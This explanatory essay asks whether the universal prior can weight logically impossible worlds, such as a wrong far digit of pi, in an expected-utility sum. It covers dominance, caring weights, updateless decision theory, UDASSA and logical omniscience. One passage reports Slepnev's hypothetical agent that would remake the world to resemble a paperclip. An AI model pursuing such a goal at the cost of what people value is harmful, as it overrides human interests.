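# Can the universal prior weight possible and impossible worlds in an expected-utility sum?

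## Possible worlds, expected utility and the universal prior

Expected utility is the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent gives a weight to each way the world might be. For each choice, it multiplies the weight of each world by the value the choice would have there, and adds up the products. It then takes the choice with the highest total. The rule doesn't specify where the weights come from. One proposal takes them from the universal prior, which favours worlds that short computer programs can generate. But an agent that cannot work out all of mathematics may also have to weigh worlds that are in fact impossible, and it is much harder to say whether the universal prior can supply weights for those.

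The question comes up in a bet on a far digit of pi. A bookmaker takes one dollar and pays back twelve if the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Nobody knows that digit. The longest computation of pi from the beginning reached 314 trillion digits and took one server nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Special formulas can compute isolated digits much further out. The University of Tsukuba (2016) used one to compute a short run of base-16 digits starting at position 10¹⁷, which is still far short of 10¹⁰⁰.

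So the bettor has to guess, even though the definition of pi settles the digit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on this kind of uncertainty, thinks the sensible guess is about 10%. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* argues that the digits of pi seem evenly spread, as far as anyone has looked, and that a reasoner with no other information should go by that pattern even without a proof of it.

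### Worlds, utilities and a small sum

A world is a complete way things might be. Two kinds of description can stand for one: the output of a program, or a set of sentences taken as true. A utility is a number for how good a result is by the agent's own lights. If P(w) is the weight of world w, and U(a, w) is the utility of taking action a in that world, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w), summed over all worlds w.

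Two worlds are enough to evaluate the bet. In one, the digit is a 7 and the agent gains $11. In the other, it is something else and the agent loses $1. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility and the worlds have weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the expected utility of accepting is 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.2. Refusing has a utility of 0, so the agent should accept.

One of those two worlds is impossible. If the digit is 3, no consistent state of affairs has a 7 in that place, and an agent that gave weight only to possible worlds would value the bet at −1. If the digit is 7, the same agent would value it at 11. The agent gets 0.2, which looks like the reasonable value, only if it also gives weight to the impossible world.

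Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the expected-utility rule needs only the ratios between weights. It works equally well for authors who interpret a weight as how much the agent cares about a world (a "caring weight") rather than how likely the world is to be real.

### From programs to weights

A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs when given a description of that machine followed by the program. Choosing a universal machine means choosing a language in which to measure the length of any program.

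A program's weight is the chance of producing it by coin tosses. If the machine's input is random, with one fair toss for each bit, the chance that it begins with a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20. For these chances to add up properly, the programs have to form a prefix-free code, which means that no program is the beginning of another. If every string counted as a program, the 2ⁿ strings of each length n would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. In a prefix-free code, any sequence of tosses begins with at most one program, so the total cannot exceed 1. The strings 0, 10 and 110 form such a code, but 11 could not be added because 110 begins with it.

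Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory in the 1960s, weighted an output by the chance that a random input would produce it. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes the resulting universal prior M as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here x is a finite string and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program is minimal if it contains only the bits that the machine has read by the time it prints the last symbol of x. The machine prints from left to right, never erases a symbol and need not halt, so a short program can describe a world that goes on forever. Hutter connects the formula to two old maxims. The sum has a term for every program that fits the observations, as Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits, and short programs have by far the largest terms, in line with Occam's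 advice to prefer simple explanations.

We can do the calculation by hand for a toy machine with only three working programs. Suppose an agent can take a bet that pays 5 if the world's third symbol is a 1 and loses 1 if it is a 0.

| Program | Weight | Output | Result of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… | −1 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… | −1 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 00110011… | +5 |

The expected utility of betting is −1/2 − 1/4 + 5/8 = −1/8, so the agent declines. Then it sees the first two symbols, 00, which the program 10 doesn't fit. The other two programs keep their four-to-one ratio, so they weigh 4/5 and 1/5 after rescaling. The bet is now worth −4/5 + 5/5 = 1/5, and the agent accepts. If the machine had a fourth program, 1110, that also printed only zeros, the all-zero world would weigh 1/2 + 1/16, because an output's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce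 it.

The three weights in the table sum to 7/8. The missing 1/8 belongs to inputs that begin with 111, on which this machine prints nothing. The real universal prior has the same kind of shortfall, so it is a semimeasure and not strictly a probability distribution.

The universal prior can also take the form of a mixture of hypotheses. In the table each program prints one definite string, but a hypothesis may be probabilistic, such as "a fair coin decides every symbol". Let ν stand for a hypothesis, ν(x) for the probability it gives to a string that begins with x, and K(ν) for the length of the shortest program that computes it. Then the mixture is

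ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν in the class.

The class consists of every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. Hutter calls these enumerable. With just two of them, "always 0" at weight 1/2 and the fair coin at weight 1/4, the string 000 gets 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/8 = 17/32. After three zeros, the coin's share of the combined weight drops from 1/3 to 1/17. M and ξ may differ, but each is always at least a fixed fraction of the other, so authors use whichever is more convenient.

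AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses an interactive version of the mixture as its beliefs and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward with a much wider class of utility functions, defined on the whole history of what the agent does and observes. For such an agent, a world is one of these histories. This is about the closest the literature comes to a worked-out expected-utility sum that uses the universal prior, and it includes only histories that some program could generate.

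### Dominance, and the choice of machine

The main argument for using this prior and no other is a property called dominance. Whatever rival weighting ρ someone proposes from the class of enumerable semimeasures,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x) for every string x,

up to a constant factor that does not depend on x. In the mixture form the reason is plain. All the terms are zero or positive, one of them is the rival itself multiplied by its weight, and a sum of such terms cannot be smaller than any one of them. If a 20-bit program computes the rival, the universal prior never falls below roughly a millionth of the rival's value on any string, however long the string is.

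A guarantee of only a millionth is still useful because it does not weaken as data accumulate. Hutter gives Solomonoff's central result for worlds in which a computable probability distribution μ produces the symbols. The result limits the expected sum, over an infinite future, of the squared differences between M's prediction and the true probability at each step. This sum is at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ) plus a constant, or about 7 plus the constant for a 20-bit distribution. Because the sum is finite over infinitely many steps, the differences must shrink towards zero.

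The argument is even simpler for a fully determined sequence such as the digits of pi. Suppose the shortest program for the digits has 1,000 bits. Then M gives every opening stretch of pi a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. That weight is the product of the probabilities M assigned to each correct digit in turn. Each probability of one half or less reduces the product by at least half, so there can be at most 1,000 of them in the whole infinite sequence. After enough digits, then, an agent with these weights would almost always predict the next one confidently and correctly.

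No agent can compute M's values exactly. Hutter proves that M is enumerable but not estimable, meaning that a program can approximate its values from below, but no program can compute how large the remaining error is. M's dominance also doesn't extend to every weighting one could define. Hutter considers the wider class of weightings that a program can approach in the limit, with estimates that may go down as well as up, and shows that nothing in that class dominates all the probability distributions in it.

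The inequality also contains a constant that depends on the choice of machine. If c bits are enough to make machine A imitate machine B, then every program for B becomes a program for A that is c bits longer, and A's prior is never lower than 2⁻ᶜ times B's. The same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is mostly harmless for people who only want to predict a long sequence, because c adds a fixed amount to the total error and the data eventually outweigh it.

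A single decision leaves no time for the data to do that. If we swap two of the toy machine's codes, so that 0 prints 00110011… and 110 prints the zeros, no weight changes by more than a factor of four. But the bet on the third symbol, before the agent has seen anything, is now worth 5/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 17/8, so the agent that declined it should now take it. The definition of the universal prior favours neither assignment of codes. Dominance shows that a bad choice of machine adds only a bounded amount to total prediction error over the long run, but it does not settle what the agent should choose today.

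### Impossible worlds and logical omniscience

Philosophers have used impossible worlds for purposes unrelated to betting, such as making sense of inconsistent stories or of arguments about rival logics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) lists four definitions of an impossible world from that literature: a way things could not have been, a world where some law of logic fails, a world where some law of classical logic fails, or a world where some sentence and its negation both hold.

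The last of these is too narrow for the bet. A description in which the far digit of pi is wrong need not contain both a sentence and its negation. The contradiction appears only when someone computes the digit, which might take longer than the universe will last. Here an impossible world is one whose description breaks a law of logic or mathematics, whether or not anyone can see that it does.

A logically omniscient agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Ordinary probability theory assumes this omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Pettigrew with the point that, if probabilities are assigned only over logically possible worlds, the agent must give probability 1 to every logical truth and may never give a set of premises a higher probability than what follows from them. Such an agent cannot be 10% confident in a claim about a digit of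 pi, because it must give the claim a probability of 0 or 1.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the classic foundation for expected utility with personal probabilities, was uneasy about this. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes, Savage considers a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general, since it concerns anything that follows logically from what a person knows.

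The universal prior does not relax the requirement and, if anything, strengthens it. A string's weight depends on which programs actually print it, so an agent with the exact weights would already know what every program does.

### Two ways for impossibility to enter

Impossibility can get into a sum over programs by two routes, and they are easy to run together. They need different treatment.

One kind of impossible world is a contradictory description. No program can calculate pi correctly and arrive at the wrong digit, so no program realises a world in which the digit is different. But a program can print the sentence "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7 and is not a 7", or print the digits of pi with a 7 forced into that position. Both outputs are valid strings, and the universal prior gives both of them weight. They become impossible only when a reader interprets them, in the second case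 as the digits of pi.

The weight they get this way is also of little use to the bettor. If the true digit is a 3 and the instruction to overwrite it takes 30 extra bits, the altered string weighs about a billionth of what the plain program for pi contributes to the true one. The bettor wanted something like one part in ten. The weight depends on the length of the overwriting instruction, which has little to do with how unsure anyone should be about the digit.

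The other route is a bounded agent's ignorance of what a given program outputs. This is a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that logic or mathematics already settles. MIRI's *New report* (2015) includes Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's definition, in which a logically uncertain reasoner can reason as if it knew a programming language and a program without knowing what the program prints. For example, an agent can understand every line of a short program that computes the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, prints it and stops. The agent can still imagine ten outputs, nine of which are impossible, and it cannot tell which nine.

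The universal prior was made for a different situation. An agent that does not know which program is running inside a sealed box can weight the possible programs by their length. The agent with the pi program in front of it knows the program. All ten imagined outputs belong to that one program, so its length gives no reason to split the weight among them. The definition of M gives the whole weight to the output that the program in fact produces, so the 10% has to come from somewhere else.

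Older texts on logical uncertainty often made the point with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, and a program that searches for a proof of it shorter than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) symbols. The example is now out of date. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. A search through Lean proofs shorter than a googol symbols would therefore succeed, so the output "no proof found" was always impossible, though careful people had treated it as possible for years. A theory of weights for impossible worlds should be able to explain why that was reasonable.

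### Four tests for a weighting

Such a theory has to produce a sum that an agent could use. Four coherence tests help assess whether it does, and a proposal can pass some and fail others.

1. The sum has to be finite. Small weights do not guarantee it. If the nth world has weight 2⁻ⁿ and utility 2ⁿ, every world adds 1 to the total and the total has no limit.

2. The weights have to form a probability distribution. They must not be negative, they must add up to 1 over all the worlds, and the weight of a string must equal the combined weight of its continuations, with nothing lost on the way.

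3. The weights have to respect logic, at least as far as the agent can follow it. A statement should not weigh more than something that plainly follows from it. The difficulty is how far to go. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) objects that no consistent assignment makes the axioms certain and leaves the millionth digit of pi at 50% for odd. Another replies that the assignment is consistent given what a person knows before doing the calculation. They are using two standards of consistency, one for an agent that sees every consequence of the axioms and one for an agent that does not.

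4. Impossible worlds need definite utilities, and weights that are stable over time. The bet pays eleven dollars in the world where the digit is a 7 only if the rest of that world behaves normally. Some philosophers admit worlds that obey no rule of inference beyond the step from a sentence to itself, and in one of those "the digit is a 7" and "the bookmaker pays if the digit is a 7" can both be true while the bookmaker does not pay. Stability is a problem even where the utilities are clear. In the puzzle that Slepnev discusses, a reliable predictor uses the parity of the millionth digit of pi as a logical coin, an unknown mathematical fact in place of a coin toss. If the digit is even, it asks the agent for $1,000. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $1,000,000, provided the agent would have paid in the other case. At even odds a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000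 = $499,500, so an agent that has not yet computed the digit would want to commit itself to paying. Later it sees a proof that the digit is even. The world with the million dollars in it has turned out to be impossible, and the request for money looks, in Slepnev's comparison, like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. If that world keeps its original weight, the agent should hand over the money, and if the proof has reduced the weight to zero, it should refuse.

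## Weighting worlds by the length of their programs

The best argument for the universal prior concerns possible worlds, and it starts with prediction. Suppose that one weighting of worlds is right and that a program could compute it, but nobody knows which weighting it is. Solomonoff showed that a predictor using the universal prior soon does almost as well as one using the right weighting, whichever that is.

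### Why the universal prior predicts well

A betting game shows why the result holds. Two gamblers, one using M and the other using the right weighting, start with $1 each and bet at even odds on a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. For each bet, they divide all their money between the two symbols in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Money on the correct symbol doubles, and the rest is lost. After n symbols, a gambler's money in dollars is 2ⁿ times the probability they gave to that whole string at the start. If a 20-bit program computes the right weighting, dominance guarantees that the gambler using M always has at least about a millionth as much money as the other. That gambler can therefore never be more than about 20 doublings behind, however long the game lasts. Each poor prediction puts them further behind on average, so poor predictions must become rare.

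Hutter calls dominance the central ingredient of the convergence proof. At each step, the proof takes the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the next symbol and M's probability for it. The expected value of this logarithm is the relative entropy, which is never negative. Over all the steps, the logarithms sum to the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x), which dominance limits to K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. The squared difference between the two probabilities is at most half the relative entropy, and this gives Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error.

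The bound covers predictions of the next symbol, but the value of a choice may depend on the whole future. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) extends the convergence to predictions many steps ahead, and to the entire infinite continuation, for any computable μ. For bets that do not influence the sequence and have bounded utilities, expected utilities must then converge as well. So an agent that has seen enough of its world will value such bets almost as it would with the right prior.

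No agent can compute M, to which defenders reply that computable approximations exist. When critics object that M depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders reply that the priors of different machines converge as data come in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two replies are in tension, since the computable approximations do not always converge. The convergence guarantee for M may therefore not hold for the priors that people can use.

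The argument also assumes that there is a right weighting for M to approach. That makes sense for the tosses of a biased coin, but it is less obvious what would make a weighting of whole worlds right, since nobody has observed worlds being drawn at random.

### What a world's weight could mean

The computer engineer Wei Dai listed four answers in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), with a problem for each.

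| What the weight measures | The problem |
|---|---|
| Belief about which world is real, if only one is | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky. Nobody has any information about the process that makes one of them real. |
| Belief about which world one is in, if all are real | Before any observation, no world seems likelier than another, yet the weights cannot all be equal. |
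| How real each world is, if reality comes in degrees | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and nobody has any information about how the degrees come about. |
| How much the agent cares about each world, if all are real | The amounts seem arbitrary too, but perhaps an agent may have arbitrary values. |

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all of them. The weights an agent has before it observes anything should express total ignorance, but nobody can write down a particular set of weights without putting some information into it. The universal prior, for instance, encodes its author's choice of universal machine. Appealing to evolution for a sensible starting point doesn't remove the problem, because evolution can only have learned from experience if it had something like a prior of its own, and that prior would raise the same question. Dai leans towards treating the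 weights as how much an agent cares about each world, because arbitrariness is less of a problem for values than for beliefs.

He had been moving towards this view for years. In *relevance of the real measure*, a post to a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist, Dai (2001) imagined two universes, A with weight 0.9 and B with weight 0.1. They are identical until an experiment, which comes out differently in A and B. A bet offered beforehand pays $10 in A and loses $10 in B. The usual calculation gives 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so an agent should accept. But an agent that cares only about what happens in B should refuse, and Dai could not see what mistake it would be making.

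Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, replied that a universe's weight determines what a person should expect to experience. In a single universe, someone who prepares only for an outcome with a 10% chance will usually do badly. Dai agreed that this holds in a single universe, where evolution would soon eliminate such people. But he argued that if universes A and B both exist, someone who cares only about B does very well in B, while everyone else does well in A. Finney answered that A's larger weight means each of us is more likely to be in A. Dai was not persuaded that this settles what anyone should care about, since people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see.

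Finney and Dai disagree about whether "more likely to find ourselves in A" describes a fact. If it does, Finney has a reason to use one set of weights over all others. Dai proposed a view that doesn't need this fact, in which all possible universes exist, none has an objective weight, and weights enter only through the utility function.

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, with all the weight on worlds where everything goes their way. Dai replied that people don't in fact care only about those worlds, and that caring weights are no easier to change at will than other values. As a test, he suggested imagining that someone had proved to you that all possible worlds are real, and asking whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets. If you would carry on much as before, you may already care more about simple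 worlds. The commenter conceded that this was a good point. The test shows that the caring view need not change anyone's behaviour, though a person who carried on as before might equally be acting on ordinary beliefs.

### Caring about simple worlds

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed the caring view in an imagined conversation between A and B. A tells B about creatures that have evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple fixed rules. The creatures have invented a doomsday device, and B hopes that they will survive. B keeps hoping even after A says that the results will stay secret, and then that nobody will run the simulation. B wants those rules, followed far enough, to lead to long and happy lives. Then A admits that the rules are actually complicated and take millions of bits to describe. B still hopes that the creatures survive, but much less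 than before.

A objects that B, who does not believe that some worlds exist more than others, has no way to say which worlds are likely. B replies that B does not need to, because B already multiplies the utility in each world by a weight for its simplicity, and this leads to the same choices. For example, the bet on the toy machine from the previous section is worth −1/8 whether the 1/2 on the all-zero world is a probability or a degree of care, so both kinds of agent decline it.

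A then objects that B does not really anticipate simple events. But B does prepare for them, because B's actions matter most to B in the worlds where simple things happen, and B cannot see what else anticipation would involve. Finally, A asks why the world looks so simple, which seems extremely unlikely if simple worlds are no more real than others. B asks by what measure it is unlikely, since A is assuming the kind of objective weighting that B rejects.

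An expected-utility sum uses only the product of weight and utility, so moving a factor from one to the other never changes a choice. However, this makes the equivalence rather easy to obtain. In the discussion of *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014), the commenter kokotajlod pointed out that suitable values could make almost any theory fit normal behaviour. For example, someone who believes in a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter could simply care more about the copies of themselves whose solar systems contain one.

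In that discussion, Garrabrant defended simplicity as the nearest thing to caring about all worlds equally. With infinitely many worlds, "equally" has no meaning until someone chooses a way of measuring them. One natural choice is to spread care evenly over the infinite strings of bits that a universal machine could receive as input. A program of n bits then gets its usual weight of 2⁻ⁿ, even though every string counts equally. Benya (Benja Fallenstein, mentioned earlier in connection with the definition of logical uncertainty) accepted most of the caring view but doubted that anyone's care falls so steeply with complexity.

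Kokotajlod also suspected that Garrabrant did not really value simplicity. He asked whether Garrabrant would go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved that simple worlds objectively have more weight. Garrabrant said that an objective weight would replace his own, and that he would not count simplicity twice. This is consistent, since the sum uses only one weight per world. But it suggests that his caring weights are partly a substitute for an objective weighting that he thinks does not exist.

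### How far can a finite brain depart from a universal prior?

In the same discussion, Dai replied to Benya with an argument that doesn't assume a preference for simplicity. He wrote that the original point of Solomonoff's theory was that the universal prior is not too different from the right prior, whatever that is, rather than that the universal prior is itself right. He thought something similar holds for how much we care about different worlds, because a brain contains a finite amount of information and so cannot distribute its care in a way that is too different from some universal prior.

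Dominance turns this into an inequality. Let c(x) be the share of a person's care that goes to worlds beginning with the string x, and suppose that a program of K(c) bits can compute it. Then, up to a constant factor,

c(x) ≤ 2^(K(c)) × M(x) for every string x.

A world's weight under M therefore puts an upper limit on how much anyone with a finite brain can care about it. A comment on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, evidently by Dai, likewise suggests that the measure may only set this limit and not determine how much we should care.

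The inequality rules out almost nothing for a single choice made before any observation. If a person's values take a million bits to describe, it lets them care about a world up to 2^1,000,000 times more than its weight under M would suggest. It sets no lower limit, so they can also care nothing for every world whose first symbol is 0, although those worlds may have half of M's weight.

It has more force once observations come in. Solomonoff's theorem covers every computable distribution, so we can substitute c for the true one. M's relative weights on what comes next will then approach the person's own, on average over worlds weighted by how much the person cares about them. This fits Dai's remark that an agent with the universal prior would look "sort of reasonable to us" even though it had the wrong values. Dai did not recommend adopting those values, and thought some other distribution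 of care was just as plausible.

### Choosing a whole policy

Caring weights go naturally with updateless choice, in which the agent picks the policy that is best by its original weights and keeps those weights after evidence arrives. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. Dai first described the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). There a world is a program that calls the agent's own code as a subroutine, so the agent's choice of output helps to determine how the program runs. Dai left the weights open. With those of the universal prior, the rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

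V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) × U(p, π), summed over all world-programs p.

Here U(p, π) is the utility of the history that p produces when the agent inside it follows π. McAllister (2011) describes two versions of the theory in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The original, UDT1, picks an output for the input the agent has received. The improved version, UDT1.1, picks the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, so that copies of the agent with different inputs can coordinate.

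The rule often agrees with ordinary updating. On the toy machine, for example, a policy must specify what to do after the symbols 00. The program 10 prints 01, so it never uses that part of the policy. The other two programs contribute −1/2 + 5/8 = 1/8, so the agent should bet. The updating agent in the previous section got 1/5, which is the same 1/8 divided by the remaining weight of 5/8.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* contains a longer example. An agent predicts the colour of each ball as five red and five white balls are drawn from an urn, and its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the right colours. The best policy over all the possible orders is to give red a probability equal to its share of the balls left. The agent thus learns from experience without changing any world's weight. In Dai's sample run it scored about −7.98, which is the base-2 logarithm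 of 1/252, where 252 is the number of possible orders of the colours.

The two approaches lead to different choices when what the agent would do in one world affects another world. Dai wrote a puzzle of this kind, called counterfactual mugging, as a short program. It has the same structure as the puzzle about the parity of a digit of pi, with a fair coin in place of the digit. The agent starts with $100, which it can give up on heads. On tails, a perfect predictor gives it $10,000 if it would have paid on heads. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. An agent that updates on seeing heads would keep its money, but the updateless agent pays because it still gives the tails world half the weight.

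The formula assumes that the agent can work out what every program will do. Dai knew that it could not, and gave his agent a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the possible histories. He called logical uncertainty an open problem. McAllister's version gives each program a set of histories that it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. This set can include histories that the program could never produce, so impossible worlds can enter an updateless sum even when every program in it is valid.

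### Finding valuable things in a string of bits

The formula also needs a utility for every program's history. That history is only a record of computation, and nothing in it is labelled as a person or a paperclip. An agent that does not know the true laws of physics therefore needs some other way to tell whether a history contains anything it values.

Slepnev's *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) proposes assigning value to strings. For example, an agent could be told to make a string that describes a paperclip as probable as possible under the universal prior. Although the prior is defined mathematically, the agent can influence the string's probability because the definition covers all programs, including those that generate worlds containing the agent, and their output depends on what the agent does. Slepnev expects that such an agent would remake our world to look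 like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. He called the idea scary because someone might try it with a description of human happiness and lose many other things that people value.

The proposal covers more than expected utility. If A is a paperclip string and B is a staple string, Slepnev's agent could try to minimise |P(A) − P(B)|, the gap between their probabilities. The weighted sum cannot express this goal because it gives each world a fixed utility, whereas another paperclip helps when paperclips are scarce across all the worlds and hurts when they are common.

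*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* keeps the expected-utility sum. It treats worlds as infinite binary sequences, weights them by the universal prior, and bounds utilities so that the sum converges. Its example is an agent that wants gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life. To apply this goal to other worlds, the essay fixes a code that translates any binary sequence into a history of the grid, including histories that break the game's rules. The utility rises with the number of cells that obey the rules and with the number of gliders among them.

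In a world like ours, the raw sequence would not look like a grid at all. The gliders might be on the screen of one computer. They still count, because some longer program runs that world and then extracts the grid from it. If p generates the world and d decodes it, the combined program contributes about

2^(−ℓ(p) − ℓ(d)) × U(d(p)),

where d(p) is the decoded output. The total includes every such pair. Gliders that a 10-bit decoder can find count for about a thousandth of what they would count for in plain view, and a 30-bit decoder reduces this to a billionth. Changing the original code changes the effective weights only by a bounded factor, which depends on the length of the translation between the two codes.

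This solves the problem of where to look but leaves a lot to the choice of utility function. One commenter objected that most of the work is identifying high-level objects within physics, and that the shortest model of a world need not contain the concepts humans use. Dai apparently asked why only the output should count. A program that prints a fragment of history from the far future must first compute everything before it. If those hidden computations matter too, the printed fragment deserves a much smaller share of the agent's care.

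### Weighting places as well as worlds

The decoding argument applies to people too. A short program can run a universe and then pick out one person's experience at one moment. This is the central idea of UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, traces it to Dai, who later gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory. In Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, the basic unit is the observer-moment, a stretch of consciousness too short to contain any noticeable change. The summary proposes treating your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal prior.

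Finney suspects that most of the weight of moments like ours comes from programs with two parts, one that creates the universe and one that selects the observer, because hard-wiring all the details of a person's experience into a program would take far more bits. The weight of a moment is then roughly 2^(−ℓ(w) − ℓ(s)), where ℓ(w) is the length of the first part and ℓ(s) is the length of the second. Exact copies add weight, since each one gives programs another way to reach the same experience.

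Suppose these weights measure how much we care, and we add up the value of moments instead of whole worlds. A 100-bit world with 10¹⁰⁰ happy moments, each worth 1, would contribute about 8 × 10⁶⁹ if every moment received the world's full weight. Under UDASSA, that weight is divided among the moments. If the programs that select the moments form a prefix-free code, their weights add up to at most 1, so the whole world contributes at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The same limit holds if the world has infinitely many such moments. For example, if the nth moment's share were 1/(n × (n + 1)), the shares would add up to 1 and the world would contribute exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

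A drawback of this weighting is that identical lives no longer count equally. If finding one person takes 10 fewer bits than finding another, the first person's happiness counts about a thousand times as much. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that this follows from applying Solomonoff's theory to one's own observations, because the shortest program that produces them includes a pointer to the observer as well as the laws of nature. *PSA*, a 2026 post on the state of the debate, lists caring more about people who are easier to find as one of the very counterintuitive results of a simplicity prior.

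Times are weighted unequally in the same way. The moment 10¹⁰⁰ seconds after the start of a universe has a short description, while a typical moment of about that age takes about 332 bits to specify. In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, the essay's author defended a penalty for remote places. Without one, Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random matter in the very distant future, would dominate the total. Dai appears to have agreed that some penalty was necessary, but he asked why it should be this one, doubting that we should care so much more about moments with simple dates than about others of roughly the same age.

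## Keeping impossible worlds out of the sum

The simplest way to handle impossible worlds is to leave them out, as standard probability theory does. A logical truth then gets probability 1 because it holds in every possible world, and a contradiction gets 0 because it holds in none. Elga and Rayo (2021) note in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that this is so whether the theory assigns probabilities to sentences or to sets of possibilities.

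### Paying for a contradiction

The usual defence of this requirement is a betting argument, and Elga and Rayo have a good sentence to try it on. Professor Moriarty, the villain of the Sherlock Holmes stories, arranges for someone to offer Dr Watson a ticket for £5. It pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

Here S means that it is sunny, W means that it is windy, and the symbols &, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The left half is true only if it is sunny, and the right half only if it is windy and not sunny. The two halves can't both be true, so the sentence is a contradiction, though few people would see this at a glance.

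Suppose an agent gives the sentence a probability of 0.1, and each pound counts as one unit of utility. The agent then values the ticket at 0.1 × 100 = £10, so it buys it for £5 and loses the £5 whatever the weather. It can also lose money by selling a bet. It gives the sentence's negation, which is a logical truth, a probability of only 0.9, so it will accept £95 for a promise to pay £100 if the negation is true, and is certain to lose £5. In general, an agent that gives a contradiction the probability q will pay up to £100 × q for a ticket that can never pay out, so it avoids such losses only if q = 0.

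It's unclear how much this proves. A bookmaker who has seen how a coin landed can also take money from people who haven't, and nobody concludes that they should have been certain about the coin. Defenders of the requirement can correctly answer that the coin bettor would have won in some possible world, while the buyer of Moriarty's ticket wins in none, but the buyer can't use this fact before noticing the contradiction. In the bet on pi, the argument rules out the bettor's 10% without showing whether 0 or 1 should replace it. Someone who settles on 0 and declines the bet will miss a certain $11 if the digit is 7.

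### Savage's challenge

Savage's 1967 remark about the remote digit of pi, which Hacking quotes, is the main challenge to leaving impossible worlds out. To meet it, a theory should be able to price a bet on the digit for someone who has not computed it, and to determine when computing it is worth the effort.

The classical theory does neither, and its failure on the second point is stranger. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Suppose the effort of looking at the note lowers utility by 1 and the explosion lowers it by a million. Under the classical theory, Watson is already certain of the solution, so answering at once is worth 0, looking first is worth −1, and he should not look.

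Elga and Rayo don't dispute that there is an ideal of perfect reasoning that Watson falls short of, and the theory could be read as describing that ideal. They only ask for a sense of "rational" in which it is rational for someone with Watson's abilities to look at the note, which is hard to object to.

### Why not relax the rules?

Elga and Rayo give some of the best reasons for staying with possible worlds. They describe the problems with the obvious repair, which is to let an agent give any probability to any sentence, including contradictions.

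Giving weight to impossible worlds can make an action's expected utility depend on how the action is described. Suppose an agent must press a piano key with the left hand and is considering the ring finger, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If the agent gives weight to worlds where these are different fingers, the two descriptions can have different expected utilities. If the first is worth 6, the second 4, and using another finger 5, the agent should use the ring finger under the first description but not under the second. Descriptions of evidence can cause the same problem. After a walk on a sunny and windy day, the agent might end up with different beliefs depending on whether it took in "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny".

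If an agent has a single set of probabilities, we cannot forbid all its obvious logical mistakes without also forbidding subtle ones. Suppose we require only that a sentence never be more probable than something it obviously entails. "It is sunny and windy", for example, could not be more probable than "it is sunny". Now take a long proof in which each line obviously entails the next. The probability cannot fall at any step, so the conclusion must be at least as probable as the first line, even if it would surprise any mathematician.

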